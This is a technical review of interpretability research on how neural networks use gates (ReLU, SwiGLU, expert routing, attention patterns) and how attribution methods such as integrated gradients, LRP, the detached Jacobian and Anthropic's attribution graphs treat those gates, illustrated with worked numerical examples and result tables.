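In these 2020 experiments the value network still received the image, so information could bypass the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, closed this route by giving the value network an input of all ones, whatever the image. The gates were then the only way for the image to affect the output. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks Via Duality*, repeated the test on larger networks, with gates copied from trained ones:

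| Network and dataset | Ordinary network | Value network receives the image | Value network receives all ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

Removing the image made almost no difference. Reordering the gates so that one layer's gates controlled another layer's neurons also made almost no difference, as long as the order stayed the same during training and testing. The four-layer convolutional network averaged 79.3% over the 23 possible reorderings.

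Gates can therefore carry all the information a network needs to classify these images, but not all the information in an input. If the absolute-value network receives 1 in place of $x$, its features are 1 and 0 for every positive $x$, and 0 and 1 for every negative $x$. Whatever the weights, its output can depend on the sign of $x$ but not on its size. In general, a network with hard gates and a constant input has the same output throughout each activation region, which is enough to assign a label but not to measure a quantity that varies within the region.

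The gate network is also a full ReLU network, in which values passing through earlier gates determine the later ones. Lakshminarayanan and Singh simplified it by removing its nonlinear functions, so that every gate tests a weighted sum of the pixels. This *deep linearly gated network* kept at least 83.5% of the accuracy of standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a harder version with 100 classes. When the gate network kept its ReLUs, the gated network came within about 3% of the standard accuracy. Some of the information in the gates therefore depends on nested conditions, which a linear gate network cannot compute.

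### Building a decision tree from the gates

A linear gate is easy to read as a program's test of whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. An *oblique decision tree* is a series of such tests, in which each result determines the next test. In *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) used such trees to label artificial data, then trained deep linearly gated networks on the labels. The value network in these models starts from a learned constant, so the data affect the output only through the gates.

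Unusually, Banerjee and colleagues had an original program to compare with the network. One tree contained 15 tests, and the network had 80 gates. Each test and each gate has a boundary where its output changes. The researchers measured the distance between boundaries on a scale from 0 for identical to 1.41 for perpendicular. Before training, every test was at least 1.17 from its nearest gate. After training, every test had a gate within 0.1, and 13 gates were within 0.3 of the tree's first test.

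They then used the gates to build a new tree:

1. Train a network on the data and group gates with similar boundaries.
2. Use the centre of the largest group as the tree's first test.
3. Split the data according to that test, and repeat the procedure on each part with a new network.
4. Stop when a part is too small or contains only one class.

On data with 20 inputs, the finished tree classified 93.1% of new cases correctly, compared with 96.1% for a linearly gated network, 90.6% for a ReLU network, and 57.3% for a standard tree-building method. With 100 inputs, the tree scored 88.2% and the gated network 94.3%. With 500 inputs, the tree scored 62.5% and the gated network 65.1%.

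The tree's tests closely matched the original ones, which is good evidence that learned gates can correspond to meaningful conditions. But the tree combines results from many networks, each trained on a different part of the data. The labels also came from a tree, and the gates were exactly the kind needed to represent that tree's tests.

### Gates and values in SwiGLU layers

Language models combine gates and values differently. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied how small language models represent whether a statement is true, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini recorded the residual stream at the final period, a token both sentences share, and found the direction along which the pairs differed most. The direction's score is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along it than a randomly chosen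 false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The score peaked in the middle layers and then fell. Removing the MLPs from the three layers after the peak raised the score in all nine models tested, by 0.019 to 0.211. Those MLPs therefore make truth harder to read along a single direction. The next step was to find out whether their gates or their values were responsible.

For one neuron, let $g_t$ and $g_f$ be the gate activations for the true and false sentences, and $u_t$ and $u_f$ the corresponding values. The difference in the neuron's output splits exactly:

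$$g_t u_t - g_f u_f = (g_t - g_f)\,\frac{u_t + u_f}{2} + \frac{g_t + g_f}{2}\,(u_t - u_f)$$

If the gates are 1 and 0.5 and the values are 3 and 2, the outputs are 3 and 1. The outputs differ by 2, of which the gate term accounts for 1.25 and the value term for 0.75.

Vicidomini also tested the split by intervention. In the three layers after the peak, both sentences received the same gate activations at the final token, namely the average for the pair, while their values stayed free to differ. A second test averaged the values and left the gates free. Unlike freezing a gate in attribution, this changes what the model computes. The table shows the change in score over 250 pairs:

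| Model | Gates averaged | Values averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2b | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +0.113 | +0.103 |

Averaging the values had two to eight times as much effect as averaging the gates in six of the seven models. In TinyLlama, averaging the gates had slightly more effect. The factor of eight, from Qwen2.5-3B, depends on a gate effect of 0.008, well below the sampling error of about 0.022 in a single score. All the changes are increases, so the experiment shows which stream obscures the truth signal more in these layers, but not which stream creates it. Vicidomini found that attention contributed more than the MLPs at the peak.

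The result also depends on whether the experimenter averages the gate before or after the activation function. Vicidomini averaged after it, and reports that averaging before it reverses the sign of the result. Suppose a neuron's gate inputs for the two sentences are 2 and −2. Swish turns them into 1.76 and −0.24, which average 0.76, so the gate is partly open for both sentences. If the experimenter averages the inputs first, the average is 0, and Swish of 0 is 0, so the gate is shut for both.

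### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Vicidomini could not apply the split to mixture-of-experts models, because the two sentences in a pair may go to different experts with different gates. Each layer of such a model contains many MLPs, called experts. A *router* multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to score the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. Each expert's execution at a given token is therefore control dependent, in the compiler writer's sense, on the router's choice. Routing is the only hard branch commonly used in language models. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures all used it.

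Ye and colleagues split the stream into a *control* part, which lies in the directions the router's matrix responds to, and a *content* part, which lies in the directions it ignores. For example, if a router reads only the first of two numbers, the stream (3, 5) splits into control (3, 0) and content (0, 5). Changing the 5 cannot alter the choice of expert at that layer. But the chosen expert receives both parts, so the control part also serves as data.

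Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the highest-scoring expert from each part. These are approximate results for six models with 32 to 128 experts per layer:

| Part of the stream | Predicts the current layer's expert | Predicts the next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 99% | 35% |
| Content | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% confirms that the split works, since the control part determines the choice by construction. However, a probe's accuracy does not measure influence. The content part predicts the current choice two-thirds of the time because it is correlated with the control part, even though it cannot influence that choice.

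Ye and colleagues describe 35% accuracy as almost no information about the next choice. This seems to understate it, because uniform guessing among 32 experts would be right only 3% of the time. Still, the content part predicts the choice much better. Information that the router doesn't use at one layer often helps determine what happens at the next, after the experts have transformed it. Similarly, a program can calculate a number in one statement and test it in another.

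A single choice of expert carries little information. Picking one of 32 gives at most 5 bits, and nine such choices in a row give at most 45, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers. But the sequence of choices can be informative. In the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon tends to follow different sequences of experts depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in Python code.

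To see what the control part represents, Ye and colleagues grouped tokens in another model, gpt-oss-20b, by their control parts across nine layers, and separately by their content parts. Ten tokens sampled from a control group included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for a content group. The control groups contained different words with a similar function, sometimes in different languages. These results cover only the highest-scoring expert at each layer, although the models usually run several. They show how the stream relates to routing, but Ye and colleagues did not test how choosing a different expert would change the model's answer.

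### Exchanging attention patterns

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, did test the effect of changing the gates, using attention. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. Their small models had two layers, which they applied six times. Each model received a graph in which every node points to one other node, and had to name the node eight steps from a given start.

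Wu and colleagues then left the trained weights unchanged and added a linear map that altered the residual stream before one extra loop. They trained one version of the map to make the loop advance one step and another to make it advance two. Both versions worked, so the same layers could perform either computation depending on the stream they received.

To find out what determined this choice in the stream, they ran both versions on the same graph and swapped the second layer's attention weights, which they call attention patterns, between the two runs. Each run kept its own values.

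| Values from | Attention pattern from | Answer counted | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step run | Two-step run | Two steps ahead | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| Two-step run | One-step run | One step ahead | 0.5% | 78.5% |

The attention pattern was therefore enough to switch the computation in most cases, even though the values came from a run doing something else.

A related experiment separates the position an attention head reads from the content it copies. Suppose the model is at node A in a graph where A leads to B and C leads to E, so its next answer is B. In a second graph, the model is at C, which leads to D. Wu and colleagues transferred one head's attention pattern from the second graph to the first. The head should then read the first graph's entry for C, which gives E. The model answered E in 77.8% of cases. When they transferred the head's whole output instead,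 the model answered D in 80.9% of cases, because the output already contained what the head had read in the second graph.

They found a similar effect in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that they fine-tuned to work out who holds a letter after a series of handovers. A learned map let the model follow eight handovers correctly in 251 of 256 cases, compared with none without the map. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads into the run without the map gave 248 correct answers, while copying only those heads' values gave none.

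These results for gates are unusually clear, but Wu and colleagues chose conditions where they could expect them. They picked three small models that already showed both one-step and two-step progress, and selected the heads in Ouro. Even so, swapping patterns in the small models failed to produce the other run's answer in about a third of cases in one direction and a fifth in the other.

### Why the results differ

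Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a gate. A ReLU gate is either open or closed, and is clearly distinct from the number it lets through. The distinction is less clear in SwiGLU, because for large $g$ the output is close to $g\,u$, and swapping the names "gate" and "value" would hardly change the formula. If Vicidomini had counted only the sigmoid in $\mathrm{Swish}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$ as the gate, the factor $g$ would have belonged with the values, and the comparison could have come out differently. In attention, a head's gates are a set of weights that determine how much each position contributes to its output.

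The tasks also differ. Following arrows through a graph mainly requires a head to find the right entry, after which copying the answer is easy, so attention patterns play a large role. The images in CIFAR-10 vary widely, so their activation patterns can too. Vicidomini's sentence pairs differ in only one word and end in the same token, so the gates may change little between them.

The value network in the deep gated network experiments learned to use the gates it was given, so the results show how much information gates can carry when the rest of the network adapts to them. The experiments on SwiGLU layers and attention patterns changed gates without changing the models' weights, so they are better evidence of how existing models use gates.

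## What do attribution methods hold fixed, and what does that remove?

Swapping gates between runs, as Wu and colleagues did with attention patterns, gives direct evidence of what the gates do, but every swap requires another run of the model. Attribution methods avoid this by replacing each nonlinear operation with a simpler one, which lets them trace credit back through the whole network in one or a few passes. They differ mainly in how they simplify three operations: the activation function in an MLP neuron, the softmax in an attention head, and the division in a normalization layer. An analyst can keep an operation's ordinary slope, average its slope over several inputs, freeze part of it, or split the credit according to a fixed rule.

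### A gate that is almost fully open

A single gated value is enough to show how much these choices matter. Let

$$f = v\,\sigma(4c), \qquad c = 2, \quad v = 5$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. This is a soft version of the program `f = 0; if (c > 0) f = v`. The gate is $\sigma(8) = 0.99966$, so $f = 4.998$. Changing $c$ to −2 shuts the gate to 0.00034 and leaves an output of 0.002, so the change removes 4.997, or nearly everything. Here is the credit that different methods give to $c$ and $v$, with starting points written as $(c, v)$:

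| Method | Credit to c | Credit to v |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the gate | 0 | 4.998 |
| Gradient times input | 0.013 | 4.998 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.431 | 4.567 |
| Integrated gradients from (−2, 0) | 2.498 | 2.500 |
| Integrated gradients from (−2, 5) | 4.997 | 0 |
| Splitting the product equally | 2.499 (to the gate) | 2.499 |

Freezing turns the function into $f = 0.99966\,v$. Since $c$ no longer appears, it gets nothing.

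Gradient times input keeps $c$ in the function, but the slope with respect to $c$ is $4v\,\sigma(8)(1 - \sigma(8)) = 0.0067$, and multiplying by $c = 2$ gives an attribution of 0.013. Because the gate is saturated, the ordinary gradient is hardly better than freezing the gate.

### Integrated gradients and the starting point

*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by averaging the slope along a path from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

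$$\text{score}(x_i) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. If the path passes through the region where the gate opens, the condition gets some credit for opening it.

How much credit it gets depends on where the path starts. From (0, 0), $c$ and $v$ grow together. The gate is already half open at the start, and a quarter of the way along it is 88% open while $v$ is only 1.25. Opening the gate therefore adds little, because there is not yet much for it to let through. The score for $v$ is

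$$5\int_0^1 \sigma(8\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{5}{8}\ln\frac{1 + e^8}{2} = 4.567$$

and $c$ gets the remaining 0.431.

When the path starts at (−2, 5), only $c$ changes, so $c$ gets the whole difference of 4.997 and $v$ gets nothing. When it starts at (−2, 0), the gate is mostly shut for the first half of the path and mostly open for the second, so $c$ and $v$ get almost equal credit.

All three results satisfy completeness, so completeness is no basis for choosing among them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and it includes the reference input and the path among the choices researchers should report. In the example, attribution from (−2, 5) measures what difference the condition made to a value that was there anyway. If we start from (0, 0) instead, it measures how the output built up from nothing, and this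 gate happens to be half open at that point.

In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over a few points, which can miss a narrow transition. From (−2, 5), five evenly spaced points give $c$ a score of 4.74, and ten give 4.997. Each point needs its own backward pass, so a more accurate score takes more computation.

### Rules that make the scores add up

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes the output backward one layer at a time and divides it among each layer's inputs. Its guiding principle, conservation, is that the total credit should stay the same from layer to layer. Ordinary gradients break this principle in several places, and much of the freezing in transformer attribution began as a way to restore it.

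For example, many recent language models normalize vectors with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and we want to explain the first entry after normalization. The root mean square is about 3.54, so this entry becomes about 0.849.

| | First entry | Second entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
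| Frozen divisor | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Drop in output when the entry is set to 0 | 0.849 | −0.566 | |

The gradient's scores add up to zero because doubling both entries would leave the normalized vector unchanged. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of credit "relevance collapse". Freezing the divisor prevents it and gives the first entry exactly the right score. But the second entry also affects the output, because it increases the divisor and so shrinks the normalized first entry. Freezing removes this effect from the scores, although the gradient estimates it fairly well.

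Attention breaks conservation too, because a head's input words affect its output through both the values and the attention weights. In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed rules that hold the attention weights and the normalization divisor fixed. Each head then becomes linear, so all its credit goes to the values.

Another solution, the *half rule*, which GIM also applies, splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. In the example, it divides 4.998 into 2.499 for the gate and 2.499 for $v$. Passing the gate's share back through the sigmoid to $c$ requires a separate rule. If that rule uses the sigmoid's ordinary slope, $c$ receives only 0.007.

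SwiGLU neurons avoid this problem because their gate is $\mathrm{Swish}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$. LRP can freeze only $\sigma(g)$ and pass the gate's full half of the relevance to $g$. For the neuron with $g = 1$, $u = 3$ and an output of 2.19, $g$ and $u$ receive 1.10 each. An analyst who says that a method "freezes the activation function" may therefore mean that the gate's input gets either none of the relevance or half of it.

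AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends the half rule to attention. It splits credit between an attention weight and the value it multiplies, and again between the query and the key. Between these two splits, it passes credit back through the softmax using the ordinary slope, so if one position has nearly all the weight, most of the credit sent to the attention weights is lost at that step.

The mathematics doesn't require an equal split. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lets the analyst choose how much credit goes to "control" paths, which run through gates, queries and keys, and how much goes to "content" paths, which run through values and the other input to a gated neuron. It replaces a gate's slope with the ratio of the gate's output to its input. In our example, this ratio passes the gate's whole share to $c$, so giving 80% to control would credit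 $c$ with 4.00 and $v$ with 1.00.

Jantsch and colleagues also measured which split between content and control worked best on factual statements that the model had to complete. They ranked components or words by their scores, removed or kept the highest-ranked ones, and observed how the probability of the right answer changed. The best split gave control about 80% of the credit for ranking attention heads and neurons, and 30–50% for ranking input words. Ignoring control altogether therefore made both rankings worse, though the best proportions may differ on other tasks. Jantsch and colleagues use an equal split by default.

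### A language model as a linear map

If an analyst freezes everything that keeps a transformer from being linear, what remains is a single linear map. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs this map for models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The method freezes three things at the values they take on the chosen input:

1. the divisor in each RMSNorm layer,
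2. the gate in each MLP neuron (for SwiGLU, the whole of $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$),
3. the attention weights in each head.

Golden then computes the derivative of the model's final vector with respect to each input token's vector. This is the *detached Jacobian*, where "detached" means that the software leaves the frozen quantities out of the derivative. It contains one matrix $J_i^+$ per token, and

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+(x)\,x_i$$

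The sum reproduces the model's output to within about one part in a million with 32-bit numbers, and one part in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output.

This accuracy follows from the algebra. The relevant layers in these models have no added constants, so each layer is a product of a linear part and a frozen part. Multiplying out the layers must therefore give the original output. The small remaining error is about the size we would expect from rounding. In the example, the frozen map gives $0.99966 \times 5 = 4.998$, while the ordinary gradient times the input gives 5.012.

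The matrices can be informative. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden broke the matrices down into their strongest input and output directions and translated these into words. The words for the output directions included "most" and "one", and those for the input directions included "bridge" and "Marin". A few directions accounted for most of each matrix.

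However, each matrix depends on the whole prompt, even though it multiplies only one token's vector. If "Marin" made a head attend more strongly to "bridge", that effect would appear in the matrix for "bridge", and the map would attribute it to "bridge". Golden points out that the map is accurate only at the input for which it was computed, and not even at nearby inputs.

Reproducing one output is also a weak test, because many linear maps can do it. In the example, all of these equal 4.998 at $c = 2$ and $v = 5$:

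$$0\cdot c + 0.99966\,v, \qquad 2.49916\,c + 0\cdot v, \qquad 1.24958\,c + 0.49983\,v$$

The first corresponds to the frozen gate, the second gives $c$ all the credit, and the third corresponds to the equal split. A SwiGLU neuron allows the same choice. Freezing $\sigma(g)$ and $u$ instead of $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ also reproduces its output exactly, but gives $g$ all the credit.

An exact map also contains no information about when it would change. Compare the original function with another in which a large $c$ shuts the gate:

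$$f_1 = v\,\sigma(4c), \qquad f_2 = v\,\sigma(16 - 4c)$$

At $c = 2$, both gates equal $\sigma(8)$, so both functions have the same output and the same frozen map. If $c$ falls to −2, $f_1$ drops to nearly 0, while $f_2$ stays at 5. If $c$ rises to 6, $f_1$ stays at 5 and $f_2$ drops. An analyst with only the frozen map cannot tell these two gates from each other or from a gate that is always open.

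*DePass*, by Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), takes a similar approach in the forward direction. It splits the residual stream into parts, such as one for each input word, and sends each part through the model separately with the attention weights, normalization and neuron activations fixed. Since no single part determines a neuron's activation, DePass divides the neuron's output among the parts according to how strongly each contributed to activating it.

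DePass does this with a softmax, which guarantees that the shares add up to one but not that they are sensible. If one part contributes 3 to the neuron's input and 99 others contribute nothing, the first gets only 17% of the output. The total is still exact, but the other 83% goes to parts that had no effect on the neuron.

The methods treat the three operations as follows. The entry for RelP, which combines LRP with attribution patching, describes the version its developers tested.

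| Method | MLP gates | Attention weights | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | ordinary slope | ordinary slope | ordinary slope |
| Integrated gradients | slope averaged along a path | slope averaged along a path | slope averaged along a path |
| LRP, 2022 rules | left to other rules | frozen | frozen |
| AttnLRP | inner factor frozen, credit halved at products | ordinary softmax slope, credit halved at products | frozen |
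| RelP | inner factor frozen, credit halved at products | ordinary slope | frozen |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | credit divided as the analyst chooses | credit divided as the analyst chooses | frozen |
| Detached Jacobian | frozen | frozen | frozen |
| DePass | frozen, output shared among parts | frozen | frozen |

### The case for freezing

Freezing can make attribution more accurate even though it discards information. RelP multiplies the difference between two activations by a coefficient from LRP instead of the gradient used in ordinary attribution patching, and it takes about the same amount of computation.

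Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the measured effects, for four of the eight models. AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | MLP outputs: AtP, RelP | Residual stream: AtP, RelP | Attention outputs: AtP, RelP |
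|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.979, 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.461, 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.942, 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.230, 0.549 | 0.395, 0.569 |

RelP did better than the ordinary gradient in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the ordinary gradient was useless and RelP was nearly perfect. The improvement was much smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest model.

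These results are strong evidence for freezing normalization and the inner factor of an activation function, as RelP did. RelP did not freeze attention in any of these runs. GPT-2 uses GELU, whose gate and value come from the same number, so whatever opened a neuron still gets credit through the value. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2, where the gate has its own weights, RelP used the half rule, which credits both inputs. The results therefore don't show what happens when an analyst gives a separate condition no credit at all.

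Patching also makes large changes, and the slope at one point can badly mispredict their effect. In the earlier example of a GELU whose input rises from −1 to 1, only the frozen slope predicted the direction of the change correctly. This may explain part of RelP's advantage. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed the treatment of GELU and normalization together, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

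DePass freezes more, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hong and colleagues gave models questions and false information, used DePass to find the words that pushed the model's internal state in an "untruthful" direction, and masked them. On one set of factual questions, the false information reduced Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking 30% of the misleading text raised accuracy to 43.1% with DePass and 25.7% with an earlier method that looked at each word's internal state directly. DePass beat the earlier method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

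However, Jantsch and colleagues found that DePass's ranking of the words in film reviews was worse than a random one. They suggest that these reviews are difficult because the sentiment is spread over many words.

A third argument for freezing comes from image recognition. The gradient of a ReLU network depends on which neurons are on, but not on how close they are to switching. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, Satkiewicz (2025) argues that neurons barely above their thresholds add noise to the gradient. Satkiewicz leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass replaces each on-off gate with $\sigma(z/0.3)$, where $z$ is the neuron's input:

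| Neuron's input | Usual gate | Softened gate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

In three standard image networks, the resulting *excitation pullbacks* highlighted recognizable parts of objects, while ordinary gradients looked like noise. Changing an image in the direction of a pullback also produced visible features of the chosen class.

The method still freezes the softened gates, because it never takes their derivatives. It only changes the values at which they are frozen, which lets some credit through to neurons that were only just off. The evidence so far is how the images look, and a clear image might come from a better account of the network's decision or merely from smoothing. Satkiewicz offers a theory under which the pullbacks would be faithful to the network, but its central assumption, that the important paths settle early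 in training, is still a hypothesis.

### Does unfreezing attention help?

The most recent broad comparison is *Matryoshka Attribution*, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), from September 2026. It uses the circuit benchmark on which Edin and colleagues tested GIM, but ranks whole attention heads and MLPs instead of the connections between them, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. *Compactness* is a new measure of how often a circuit prefers the right answer, averaged so that small circuits count as much as large ones. These are averages over 12 combinations of model and task:

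| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP with frozen attention | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with ordinary attention slopes | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

A random order gets a CPR of about 0.25, since the largest circuits contain most of the model whatever the ranking.

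RelP's two versions and AttnLRP differ only in how they treat attention, so comparing them shows the effect of freezing it. On the name-completion task, restoring the ordinary slopes raised CPR from 0.25 to 1.41 in GPT-2 but lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 in Llama. Overall, it improved only 3 of the 12 combinations and made 8 worse. AttnLRP, which also halves the credit at each product, beat the frozen version of RelP in 11 of the 12.

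Freezing attention therefore removes something that these tasks need, but the ordinary slope is an unreliable way to restore it. One likely reason is the double counting that halving is meant to correct. Conserving the total credit isn't enough either. Arora and colleagues tried a rule that does this when passing credit through the softmax, and it averaged 0.56, less than freezing.

Integrated gradients, which doesn't freeze anything, did about as well as AttnLRP when it used enough steps. Its CPR was 0.82 with 5 steps, 1.30 with 10, and 1.29 with 30.

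Matryoshka Attribution learns its scores by intervening on the model. Each training step has four parts:

1. Choose at random how many components to keep.
2. Convert the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to this number.
3. Run the model with each component's output blended between its normal value and its value on another input, according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model would favour the right answer more.

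The model recomputes its gates in every run, so a component that matters only because it opens a gate can get a high score. The method samples different numbers of components during training to learn one ranking for circuits of all sizes. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which ranks connections using hidden test data, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

On compactness, though, it is barely ahead of integrated gradients. A CPR of 2.06 again means that the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which the method trains them to do.

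The benchmark also measures something other than how well a method predicts the effect of one change. Patching components one at a time measures each effect directly, yet even in the better of its two directions it scored 0.92 lower on average than Matryoshka Attribution on the test data. RelP's low score here is therefore consistent with its close agreement with patching, especially since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze attention.

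### What a frozen gate can answer

Freezing the gate gives an exact answer when the question is about the value and the value does not affect the gate. If $v$ falls from 5 to 3 in the example, the frozen map correctly predicts an output of 2.999. Similarly, freezing the attention weights shows how much a head copied from each position, and how much that contributed to a logit with later gates also held fixed. This may be enough for an analyst who wants to know which word supplied the content of an answer.

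The frozen map does not show that $c$ opened the gate, which direction of change in $c$ would shut it, or how large a change that would take. The map is almost the same at $c = 1$ as at $c = 2$ because the gate is still 98% open at $c = 1$, even though $c$ is then only half as far from the point where the gate is half shut. Attribution graphs have the same limit wherever they freeze attention weights.

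Comparing frozen maps from two inputs recovers part of what freezing removes. The map multiplies $v$ by 0.99966 at $c = 2$ and by 0.00034 at $c = -2$, so an analyst can see that the gate changed. If the inputs differ only in $c$, the analyst can also conclude that $c$ caused the change. If they differ in several ways, as two prompts usually do, finding the cause still requires changing one thing at a time and letting the model recompute the gate.

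## What has gone missing from attribution graphs of real language models?

An *attribution graph* shows how a language model arrived at its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal computation, and its edges show how much each piece contributed to later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They froze the attention weights and normalization factors, and they report that on some prompts the graphs therefore left out the part they wanted to explain.

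### Building a graph

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced the model's MLPs with a *transcoder*, a separate network trained to predict each MLP's output from its input. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million units, called *features*, of which an average of 235 were active per token. A feature often responds to something a person can recognize, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.

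A feature computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream. If the sum is above a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds fixed vectors to the MLP outputs of its own layer and later layers. Otherwise it adds nothing.

To build a graph for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues change the model in three ways:

1. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction.
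2. They add back the transcoder's error as a constant, so that the model's output on this prompt stays exactly the same.
3. They freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalization layers.

The path from one feature to the next is now linear. The sum entering any feature therefore splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, input tokens and errors, and these contributions are the edges. Suppose a feature at position $j$ has activation $f$ and writes a vector $d$, and a later feature at position $i$ reads the direction $e$. Leaving out normalization, the contribution through one attention head is

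$$f \cdot a_{ij} \cdot (d\,W_{OV} \cdot e)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. If $f = 4$, $a_{ij} = 0.9$ and the last factor is 0.5, the contribution is 1.8. If the head had given position $j$ a weight of only 0.05, the contribution would have been 0.1. The graph includes the 1.8, but it treats $a_{ij}$ as a constant, so no edge leads to whatever made the weight 0.9 instead of 0.05.

An edge usually combines many such paths, some through several heads in a row. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%.

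### Conditions in the MLPs

Graphs built this way still contain many of the conditions in the MLPs, because anything that helps push an active feature above its threshold has an edge to that feature. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" both feed a feature that responds to this combination, which feeds another for sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95.

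The transcoder may even recover conditions that freezing a SwiGLU gate would hide. Unlike a SwiGLU neuron, a transcoder feature has only one weighted sum, so inputs that opened the original gate can contribute to that sum like any others. But the transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output, and it may do so by a different mechanism from the MLP's.

The edges also don't show which inputs a feature needs to stay active. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and two incoming edges of 1.5 and 1. Its activation is 2.5, and removing either input brings the sum below the threshold, so the activation drops to 0. If the threshold were 0.5, the edges would be the same, but the feature would stay active after either input was removed. By default, the graph also leaves out features that stayed below their thresholds.

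### Two prompts the graphs fail to explain

Attribution graphs have no edges into the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. According to the graph, the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt.

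This is correct but leaves out why the model copied that word rather than another. Researchers had already worked out the mechanism, called *induction*, in small models. One attention head marks "Sally" as a word that came after "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, a later head attends to the marked word and copies it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that on this prompt their graph explains less than the older methods did.

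The second example is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers B. In the graph, this answer comes from the letter B in the question and a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

In both cases, the graph correctly identifies the source of the copied content. Similarly, when a program looks up an entry in a list, a data-only tracker would follow the entry but not the index that selected it.

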